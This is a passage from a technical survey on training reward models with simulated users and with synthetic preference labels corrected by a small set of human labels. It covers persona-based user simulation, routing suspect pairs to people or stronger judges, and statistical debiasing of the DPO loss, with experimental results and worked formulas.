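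The disagreement check in step 6 narrows that range, because regenerating data when users disagree too much limits how far any simulated user can differ from the rest. Singh and colleagues wanted users to overlap so that the policy could apply what it learned about one to another, but people with unusual tastes may benefit most from personalisation.

### FSPO with real people

The researchers tested the FSPO policy on 50 people recruited online, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person first labelled some pairs, which went into the policy's prompt, and then compared its answers to new questions with another model's. There were 11 questions in all. People preferred FSPO's answers to the base model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the dataset's responses 72% of the time.

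FSPO beat the base model 82.6% of the time with simulated users. With real people, its margin above the 50% expected by chance was a little over half as large. This is still encouraging for a policy trained only on simulated users.

It is unclear how much of the advantage came from personalisation. In the tests with simulated users, ordinary IPO without any information about the user beat the base model 72.4% of the time. Neither of FSPO's opponents in the human test was trained this way, so some of FSPO's 68% win rate could reflect answers that nearly everyone liked better. The study also covered only recommendations on subjects such as travel, and left out questions about values and politics.

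### Twins of 530 people

A larger study included the missing comparison. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 of the people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B
- a model with a description of the user in its prompt
- the generic model after DPO training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings
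- the generic model after a form of DPO that also learned a short numerical code for each user

After one reply from each model, people chose the individually trained model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled one in 28.5% and the generic one in 22.0%. They chose the model with a written description in 17.7%, largely because its replies were shorter. After full conversations, people rated the individually trained model only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Most of the benefit came from training on varied human preferences, and little from matching those preferences to the individual.

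Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play a twin of each participant. The twin received the participant's demographics, self-described values and written wishes for how AI should behave. In one condition, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same kind of topic before ranking the models.

On average, the twins' rankings closely matched the human ones. The researchers estimated each model's strength from the human rankings and from the simulated ones, and the estimates had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. However, each correlation is based on only four models, and the twins that read real conversations ranked the pooled model first instead of the individually trained one.

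The results for individuals were much worse. Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which for four models counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite order and divides by six. A tau of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. For an upper bound, they compared each person's ranking with the scores that person had given the four models in the same trial.

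| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own scores | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |

A tau of 0.22 means that about 61% of the pairs of models were in the same order, and 0.11 means about 56%. Picking a favourite at random would be right 25% of the time, and always picking the individually trained model would be right about 33% of the time, based on odds estimated from the human rankings. The twins that held their own conversations had a detailed profile of each person but did no better than always picking that model.

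### Why averages can match when individuals do not

Both results are possible because an average doesn't show who gave which answer. Suppose four people rate a poem 1, 2, 4 and 5. A simulator that predicts 3 for everyone gets the average right. One that predicts 5, 4, 2 and 1 gets the average and the spread right, but is wrong about all four people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) calls these levels of accuracy item-mean, distributional and individual fidelity. Its review found 52 empirical papers that had used language models as stand-ins for people. Of these, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked the distribution, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions.

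A reward model can learn how preferences differ between people only if each simulated user chooses as the person it represents would. If a simulator gives each poem the right number of votes but assigns them to the wrong people, the model can't learn from the data that the same readers keep choosing unrhymed verse.

Averages can also match because people and simulators share biases. In PRISM-X, longer conversations were more likely to rank first, by about the same amount for people and twins, and the two fine-tuned models wrote the longest replies. Some of the near-perfect correlation may therefore come from a shared preference for length. A simulator would be less reliable for comparing models that differ in a trait that raises its ratings but not people's.

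### Position, topics and manner

Some of the twins' errors come from the order in which the prompt lists the models. Twins that held their own conversations chose the model listed first 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. For twins that read real conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People chose the model in each of the four positions between 23% and 29% of the time.

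Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so its effect largely cancelled out in the averages, but it added noise to every individual ranking. Ranking the same conversations several times in different orders and averaging the results would probably raise the taus. FSPO's filter for order should remove many such errors from its training labels, though it would also discard close pairs.

The twins also chose different topics than people did. Asked to discuss something controversial or important to them, they often chose universal basic income, remote work or work–life balance. Only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. People also brought up recent events that GPT-4o's training data didn't include.

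Messages from different twins were much more alike than messages from different people. In every topic area, the distances between twins' messages were so much smaller that the two distributions hardly overlapped. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people varied most.

GPT-5.4 rated the messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and naturalness. The twins averaged 3.4 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for people, and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for people. The twins also tended to recite details from their profiles. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites similar results from a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people playing customers, in which the simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style.

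These differences change the responses that a reward model trains on. The chatbots in PRISM-X were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated with twins than with real people. Flattery from either side predicted slightly more flattery from the other in the next turn when the user was a real person, but a more flattering twin predicted a less flattering chatbot. Simulated conversations would therefore give a reward model few examples of the mutual flattery that can build up in real ones.

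GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompting as common but fairly simple. They recommend randomising the order of responses, starting conversations from current news and matching the simulator's style to real users' style. These steps should help with position bias and the choice of topics, but they add no information about an individual's tastes.

### Longer descriptions and past judgments

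A longer persona is one way to supply that information. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates profiles with far more attributes than earlier methods and reports better personalisation and closer matches to survey results. *Item-Mean Surrogates*, however, finds that richer personas fail to make simulations faithful to each person. Both results can be true if the extra detail mainly improves averages.

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites mixed results for "digital twins", simulations built from extensive information about real people. In one set of results, the twins reached 0.717 accuracy, or 87.7% of the human ceiling, but their answers varied much less than people's. On new kinds of material, the twins' responses correlated with their human counterparts' at only about 0.20 on average and drifted towards the average response. Twins can therefore be accurate on familiar questions while poorly capturing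 what makes a person different.

A person's earlier choices may be more useful for simulating them than a description. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose A, B or neutral. The interface recorded what the annotators opened and for how long. Afterwards, they watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

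To simulate an annotator, a language model reads one to eight of that person's past judgments, with or without the explanations and interface records. It then predicts whether the annotator would have a preference between two new replies and, if so, which one they would choose. The researchers tested four language models on judgments left out of the examples. The table shows accuracy averaged across the models and numbers of examples.

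| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The spoken reasons helped most, though they took about five times as long to collect as the interface records. With eight examples and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than without them. Examples from the person being simulated also worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models learned something specific to that person.

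The method learned little about how individual annotators differ. It did not clearly beat a rule that always guesses each annotator's most common label. On the roughly one-fifth of pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, it was right only 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three labels. He and colleagues treat this as a real but modest success, because predicting the majority label would always be wrong on these pairs.

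Annotators who often disagreed with the majority were harder to simulate on both tasks, and those who often chose neutral were much harder to simulate on helpfulness. This is a serious limitation for reward diversity, because the simulator works worst for the people whose labels would add preferences that the pooled data don't already represent.

Training on a longer history may work better than putting a few examples in a prompt, because personal habits are easier to detect across many decisions than in one. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators in each of two datasets, who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained why. On one of the datasets, a simple classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 annotations by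 the same person.

Models fine-tuned on one annotator's history imitated that person better than models given up to 50 examples in their prompt. Chen and colleagues improved the imitation further with preference pairs, using the target annotator's answer as preferred and another annotator's answer to the same question as rejected. Both answers were legitimate, so the label reflected how the target annotator judges rather than which answer was better. But the method needs a substantial record from each person, a requirement that personas are meant to avoid.

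*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tries to improve user descriptions by training a model to write ones that make simulated conversations resemble the originals. An automatic judge scored the resemblance. On 100 pairs of simulations, it agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time when its scores differed by one point and 97.4% when they differed by at least three. These checks concern how users talk, which a simulator could imitate without predicting which response a user would choose.

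### Changing the persona or changing the model

In a preliminary study of tutoring transcripts, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that labels depended mainly on the model and much less on the persona it was given. If personas worked as intended, a simulated user's choices would depend much more on the persona than on the model. Four language models each labelled 825 remarks by tutors three times, once with each of two personas drawn from education experts' doctoral theses and once with no persona.

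Agreement (kappa) was between about 0.68 and 0.90 when the researchers changed the persona but kept the same model, and only 0.48 to 0.64 when they changed the model but kept the same persona. The personas did not bring GPT-4o closer to the experts either. In simulated debates on 336 remarks that the experts had initially disagreed about, it reached their eventual decision 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without.

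The two experts worked in the same field on the same project, so their personas probably differed less than those of a retired nurse and a teenage gamer would. The task was to assign categories, such as giving a hint or praising effort, and some of the disagreement between models may reflect differences in skill. Still, the study suggests that 1,500 personas played by one model could share much of that model's judgment.

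Using several models, as AlpacaFarm and FSPO did at different stages, adds variety, but it may not match the variety among people. Zhang and colleagues asked five models and three people which facts about a user should affect an answer. Average kappa was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and only 0.30 between models and people. The low agreement between models and people arose mainly because people considered about 20% of the facts relevant and the models 40% to 60%, so a panel of all five models would mostly have repeated the mistake of counting too many facts as relevant. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models alone have not removed the difference.

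### Suitable uses

Simulated users are most useful for comparing methods or models that differ clearly. In both AlpacaFarm and PRISM-X, they roughly reproduced the human ranking, and their mistakes involved closely matched systems. A researcher can use simulation to drop weak methods cheaply and save human judges for the finalists. The result is less trustworthy if a method is trained and evaluated on labels from the same simulator, because it may score well by fitting that simulator's preferences.

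Moderate evidence also supports using personas to train a policy that adapts to real people's choices, as FSPO does. The simulated users only have to teach the policy how to adapt. To measure how well it adapts, developers would need to compare it with a policy trained on the same preferences without personalisation, and have each person judge answers written for them.

Estimating how a population is divided is riskier. Some methods adjust the set of personas to match known human distributions. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) does this with personality tests, and reports that simulated groups come closer to human results with personas than without. But a simulated group can have the right mix of personalities and still split differently from the real population when choosing between two chatbot replies. Developers would need some human preference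 data from the same population to check whether the splits match.

Many studies don't specify a population precisely enough for such a check. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona experiments and found that 43% concerned an undifferentiated "general population". Only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

Personas can be less realistic when they are used to look for failures. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the whole range of possible opinions, including rare and hostile ones, without reproducing how common each opinion is. A developer can use such personas to find the kinds of users a chatbot serves badly, even without knowing how many real people resemble them. The paper recommends that personas complement human research participants rather than replace them.

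The evidence does not support treating a simulated user's labels as those of a particular person. If a developer replaced the 530 PRISM-X participants with their simulated twins, a reward model trained on the pooled labels might change little, but a model trained to learn each person's own reward would lose most of the differences between participants.

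## Combining synthetic labels with a small number of human labels

Most developers can afford some human labels, and even a few thousand can improve a much larger set of synthetic ones. Developers can have people label the pairs that the teacher is most likely to get wrong. Alternatively, they can have people label a random sample, then measure how the teacher's labels differ from the human ones and correct for the difference across the whole dataset.

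### Predicting which mix of labels works best

HyPER, short for Hybrid Preference Router, decides which pairs to send to people by predicting how good a reward model each mix of labels would produce. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained the predictor on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. Miranda's blog post *Hybrid preferences* (2024) explains the process:

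1. The researchers combine human labels for some pairs with GPT-4's labels for the rest, train a reward model on the mix and measure its accuracy on RewardBench, a common test for reward models. They repeat this for many mixes.
2. They describe each mix by counts, such as how many of the pairs sent to people had long prompts or two very similar responses.
3. They fit a quadratic regression that predicts the reward model's accuracy from these counts.
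4. For a new dataset, they simulate many ways of dividing the pairs between people and the teacher, and use the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

A quadratic can represent a benefit that shrinks and then reverses. For example, if the reward model's accuracy is 80 + 3h − 0.5h², where h is the number of complex prompts sent to people, in thousands, accuracy peaks at 84.5 when people label 3,000 prompts. Beyond that, replacing more of GPT-4's labels with human ones lowers accuracy, which can happen because human labels are noisy.

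Reward models trained on the best mix of human and GPT-4 labels scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either alone. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels was enough to beat human labels alone. The gain was only 2–3% when the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because HyPER optimizes its mix for RewardBench scores. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models for Skywork-Reward-V2 and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. HyPER also needs a large set of pairs with both human and synthetic labels before it can save any human work, so it is worth using only if its predictions carry over to other datasets, as Miranda and colleagues report they did.

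Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that GPT-4 can handle simple prompts on its own, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

### Sending people the suspect labels

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF) finds likely mistakes without a set of pairs that have both kinds of label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first have GPT-4o label every pair and train a reward model on the labels. They then calculate a margin for each pair:

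margin = r(response GPT-4o chose) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

The reward model mainly learns patterns that recur across many pairs. A negative margin therefore suggests that GPT-4o's label for a pair conflicts with its labels for similar pairs. RIME uses the same idea to filter labels for robots, but RLTHF sends some suspect pairs to people.

The researchers sort the pairs by margin and look for two sharp bends in the curve. If the upper bend is at a margin of 3, the method keeps GPT-4o's labels above 3 and reverses those below −3 without human review. People start labelling at −3, where the correct label is less certain. They don't label the pairs between the two bends, because the researchers expect GPT-4o to be right only slightly more than half the time there and think labelling these pairs would use the budget inefficiently.

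The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the GPT-4o labels with higher margins. Each human label appears four times so that the far more numerous GPT-4o labels don't outweigh the human ones. Early rounds leave out many doubtful GPT-4o labels, and later rounds leave out fewer as the data become cleaner.

In the main experiments, the researchers used a random quarter of each dataset. In every round, they added human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. After six or seven rounds, the final reward model relabelled all the pairs. The researchers then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' outputs with those of the starting model.

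| Labels used for DPO | Chatbot replies: win rate | Reddit summaries: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The reward model's accuracy on test pairs also rose. For chatbot replies, GPT-4o alone was right 74.7% of the time. When humans labelled 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%, and another reward model trained on the relabelled dataset reached 91.8%.

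Both the human labels and the selection of training data were necessary. In a test that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels, but neither repeating them nor dropping doubtful labels, gave 75.8%, while the full method gave 87.7%.

However, the "human" labels in these experiments were partly synthetic. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used existing datasets instead of asking people to label pairs. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels for chatbot replies and 20% for summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout.

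After this step, every "human" label matched a reward model's label. The 91.8% accuracy therefore measures how well one reward model can reproduce another's labels, which are much more predictable than those of real annotators.

Some of the reversed labels were probably mistakes, because policies trained on the altered labels did better than policies trained on the originals, with Claude as the judge (55.7% against 51.0% for chatbot replies). Others may have been sincere choices that most people would not have made. A developer who sent the suspect pairs to real people would get back both mistakes and sincere but unusual choices, and repeating each label four times would amplify both.

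### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair because the two responses are about equally good, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. A better judge may label an unfamiliar pair correctly, but helps little when people would disagree about which response is better.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (NeurIPS 2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Their model compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one, because separate scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same response very different scores, while a direct comparison has only one correct value.

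The model predicts a difference in reward, g, and measures how unfamiliar the pair is:

u = √(1 + c · v)

Here v is a variance that is larger for pairs less like the training data, and c is a constant. For a completely familiar pair, u is 1. The final estimate is g/u, which makes the model less confident about unfamiliar pairs. If u is above a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower model that reasons before giving a verdict.

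The researchers trained the fast model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and compared this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| About 10%, most unfamiliar | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| About 10%, random | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| About 43%, most unfamiliar | 91.6% | 81.9% |
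| About 43%, random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending fewer than half the pairs to the stronger judge gave most of the benefit of sending them all. RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed to expose a preference for style over content, required sending a larger share.

The effect on policies was smaller. When the researchers used the system as the reward in reinforcement learning, sending 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the policy's score on a chat benchmark from 28.1 to 29.8. Choosing the comparisons at random, with about the same number of calls, gave a score of 28.5.

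Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, but they didn't test this. It should work best for unfamiliar pairs where people have a clear preference. On close pairs, one person's label may be nearly random, and buying several labels for each would use up the budget quickly.

### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu and colleagues used human labels on a much larger scale to build Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many with labels from language models. People checked a small share of the pairs, and their judgments guided how the team handled the rest.

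Before anyone judges a pair, a language model writes notes on it. These include the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good response should contain, and a short guideline for judging it. People check these notes and choose the better response, which produces the "gold" labels. Language models produce the "silver" labels. The process then repeats three steps, eight times in all:

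1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve unchecked pairs with similar conversations and notes. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the number of retrieved pairs is 8 when p is 0.5 or lower and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when it is higher. A pair that the model gets wrong therefore brings in eight similar ones, while a correct choice with a p of 0.6 brings in four and one with a p of 0.9 brings in one.
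3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair includes similar gold pairs with their human labels, so the models can see how people judged comparable cases. Each model votes several times, and the researchers combine the results across models.

People also label more pairs in each round, which enlarges the gold set. This stage covered about a million pairs.

The second stage processed the remaining pairs without further human work. The researchers kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again with human examples in the prompt. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only the gold labels. A second filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

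The process selected 26 million of the 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding some of the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. However, filtering by agreement can also remove minority preferences.

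In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not produce a better reward model than the small starting set. Training on about 290,000 filtered pairs was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of filtering new pairs in the first round to find out which steps mattered. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting reward model, which could easily be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Putting retrieved human examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points over plain teacher labels, at almost no extra cost once the human labels existed.

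A second experiment shows that much of the human advantage came from how people worked:

| Information available to the annotators | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| Plus the notes on each pair | 72.1 |
| Plus the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels could come from differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much more convincing.

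In the full protocol, annotators could ask a language model to run code or help with a difficult question, but had to make the final decision themselves. Judging by the description of the pipeline, the language models in the other condition could not search the web. A teacher with the annotators' tools might close some of the gap, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weak judges may explain why filtering by language models helped so little.

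They tested these changes only in the first of eight rounds, because each round depends on the one before and repeating the whole process would have taken too long. It is therefore unclear how much each change contributed as the gold set grew.

### Correcting an average

All these methods use human labels to find better data, but none of them directly measures how far the teacher's remaining labels differ from people's. Statisticians have a simple method for this. Suppose that a teacher prefers response A in 70% of 10,000 pairs, where A always comes from a new policy and B from an old one. People label a random 200 of these pairs. On the 200, the teacher prefers A 72% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The teacher therefore overstates A's share by 12 points, and the corrected figure is

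70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%

Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The estimate is right on average even if the teacher is very inaccurate, provided the 200 pairs are a random sample.

Being right on average doesn't make a single estimate precise. The standard error of the corrected figure is

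√(variance of the differences between human and teacher labels / 200 + variance of the teacher's labels / 10,000)

If a preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0, and people and the teacher disagree on 20% of pairs, the variance of the differences between their labels is 0.20 − 0.12², or about 0.186. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. The 10,000 teacher labels add about as much precision as 50 more human labels would.

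In this example, the corrected figure would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone if people and the teacher disagreed on more than about 25% of pairs. Disagreement at that level is common; GPT-4, for instance, differed from the majority of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers on 35% of pairs.

A tuned version of the formula avoids this problem by giving the teacher less influence:

corrected share = 60% + λ · (70% − 72%)

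With λ = 1, the result is the same 58% as before, and with λ = 0, the developer ignores the teacher. At 20% disagreement, a λ of about 0.6 gives the most precise estimate in this example, 58.8% with a standard error of 2.8 points. This is about as precise as 300 human labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected AI judge is only sometimes more precise than human labels alone. This depends on how often the judge is right when people prefer A and when they prefer B, and on how often people prefer each.

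A single correction can also fail when the teacher's errors differ between groups. Suppose a developer wants to compare two policies, and the teacher overstates the first one's win rate by 10 points and the second one's by 2. Subtracting the same average error from both leaves the difference between them wrong by 8 points. Mozer shows that collecting more human labels doesn't reduce this bias if the developer still pools them into one correction. The developer needs a separate correction for each policy, and therefore human labels for each.

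### Correcting the training loss

Reward learning depends on which kinds of response people prefer, so correcting one overall percentage is not enough. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the DPO loss. They call the method debiased DPO (DB-DPO). The teacher labels a large set of pairs and also labels the pairs that people have judged. The loss is

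loss = average over teacher-labelled pairs of ℓ(teacher's label) − average over human-labelled pairs of w · [ℓ(teacher's label) − ℓ(human label)]

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with the given label, and w is a weight that equals 1 when both sets of responses come from the same source. The bracket is zero on a human-labelled pair where the teacher and the person agree. Where they disagree, the correction pushes the policy away from the teacher's choice and towards the person's.

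If all the pairs in the worked example were alike and w were 1, the corrected loss would simplify to

0.58 · ℓ(A) + 0.42 · ℓ(B)

This is the loss for a soft label of 0.58. Training on the teacher's labels alone would push the implied reward gap between A and B to 0.85, while the corrected loss is lowest at a gap of 0.32. Real pairs differ, so the correction depends on the policy using the human-labelled pairs to learn which features the teacher misjudges. A bias that appears in only a few of those pairs will be hard to correct.

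The weight w matters when the human-labelled responses come from a different model. It compares how likely each model is to write the two responses:

w = [π_AI(y₁|x) / π_Hum(y₁|x)] · [π_AI(y₂|x) / π_Hum(y₂|x)]

In this formula, π_AI is the model that wrote the teacher-labelled responses, and π_Hum is the source of the human-labelled ones. If π_AI is twice as likely as π_Hum to write the first response and 1.5 times as likely to write the second, the pair counts three times. This weighting makes the human-labelled set resemble the teacher-labelled one. It can't correct for responses that never appear in the human-labelled set, and a few very large weights can make the correction unstable.

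The probabilities under π_Hum are often unknown, so Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pairs from the two sources and calculated the weights from its predictions. Weighting helped only slightly. On summaries, it raised DB-DPO's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, which is within the margin of error.

Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Under their stronger set of assumptions, the limit is proportional to

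√(v/N) + √(v · ν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights)

where N is the number of teacher labels, n is the number of human labels, ν is the rate at which the two disagree, and v measures the complexity of the set of possible policies. Halving the disagreement rate reduces the second term as much as doubling the number of human labels. A better teacher can therefore save human work even when the developer plans to correct its errors.

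The proof's assumption that rewards stay within fixed limits matters in practice. When the teacher chose A and a person chose B, the correction for that pair equals w times the implied reward gap between A and B. This term is linear in the gap and has no minimum, so the policy can keep lowering it by making A less and less likely. Ordinary DPO has no such term. With few human labels, a developer would need to watch for overfitting and stop training early.

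### DB-DPO with 5% to 30% target labels

Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single chatbot replies. They deliberately gave the teacher a different bias in each task, towards the first response, longer summaries, or text that the teacher would be likely to write. The teachers' labels matched the target labels 63% to 67% of the time.

The target labels in these experiments came from models rather than directly from people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels for summaries and chatbot replies, and a sentiment classifier supplied them for film reviews. The experiments therefore show how well the method can correct one model's labels to match another's.

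The researchers varied the number of target labels only for summaries, using 14,764 prompts. The table shows how often Haiku and a second judge, GPT-6 Luna, preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries. Ordinary DPO used the same mix of labels without correction.

| Share of target labels | DPO, judged by Haiku | DB-DPO, judged by Haiku | DPO, judged by GPT | DB-DPO, judged by GPT |
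|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 81.6% | not applicable | 77.2% | not applicable |

DB-DPO did better at every level. Haiku's judgements are somewhat biased towards it, because Haiku also produced the labels used for the correction. GPT was not used in training, and with GPT as the judge, the gain at 5% was 0.4 points, within the margin of error of about 1.2. The gains at the other levels were about 2 points. The margins of error account only for the choice of test prompts, and a second training run could give different results.

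With 20% target labels, DB-DPO also raised the win rate on film reviews from 83.1% to 86.8%. On chatbot replies, it raised the win rate from 57.0% to 59.7% when Haiku was the judge and from 53.8% to 55.4% when GPT was the judge, with margins of error of 1.9 points.

The main results don't include a policy trained only on the target labels. In these experiments, 20% of the summary prompts is nearly 3,000 pairs, which might be enough to train a fairly good policy. The results therefore show that correcting the teacher's labels worked better than treating them as true, but not that using the teacher's labels worked better than discarding them.

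The same paper introduces debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. During training, the policy and the starting model write new responses, and the teacher estimates how often people would prefer the policy's. The researchers subtract the teacher's average error on the human-labelled pairs from this estimate, weighting the pairs so that they better resemble the current policy's responses. They limit each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25 to keep training stable, but the correction then no longer removes all the bias.

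DIPO's results were mixed. With 20% target labels, it raised the summary win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku was the judge, but the uncorrected version scored slightly higher when GPT was the judge. With 30%, the uncorrected version scored 68.8% and DIPO 63.5%, again with GPT as the judge. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a term based only on target labels, did much better. However, this term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so some of the gain may come from weaker regularisation.

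### A test with real human labels

Stronger evidence comes from image generation. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar correction with 1,250 image pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The model's labels matched human labels on about 83% of pairs in the main dataset but gave too little weight to photorealism.

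They included the comparison missing from Xia and colleagues' experiments. The table shows PickScore results for the smaller of two image models. PickScore is an automatic measure trained on human preferences.

| Training labels | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 |
| The same, plus 3,750 uncorrected teacher labels | 21.71 |
| The same, plus 3,750 corrected teacher labels | 21.91 |
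| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 |

Adding uncorrected teacher labels made the result slightly worse on this measure, but adding corrected ones made it about as good as using four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, where the teacher agreed with people on about 93% of pairs, correction made little difference.

About 20 people then compared images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model's images to the uncorrected model's 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred images from the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected model's 54.0% of the time overall. The correction therefore recovered part of the benefit of the missing human labels, but less than it appeared to when measured by PickScore.

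Poor teacher labels still hurt performance after correction. When the researchers replaced the teacher's labels with random ones that were right only half the time, the corrected model scored 21.65, which was better than the uncorrected model's 21.56 but worse than using the 1,250 human labels alone. As with the simple average, the correction removes bias but can add noise.

The correction also needs human labels that the teacher hasn't trained on. If the teacher has memorised the human labels, it will match them and still make mistakes on other pairs, so the measured error will be too small. Pham and colleagues saw signs of this when the model learned from its own labels, where correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84.

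### Using targeted labels for correction

A developer may want to use the same human labels both to fix suspect pairs and to correct the rest. The simple correction doesn't allow this, because suspect pairs contain far more errors than average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a solution for evaluation studies. The AI judge rates everything, and people rate a sample that oversamples cases where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Because the researchers set each case's chance of selection, they can adjust for it afterwards.

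Suppose that a reward model marks 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example as suspect. People label a random 100 of these and a random 100 of the other 8,000. The teacher overstates A's share by 40 points on the suspect pairs and by 5 points on the others. Averaging all 200 labels equally would give an error of 22.5 points and a corrected share of 47.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives

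0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points

and the corrected share is again 58%.

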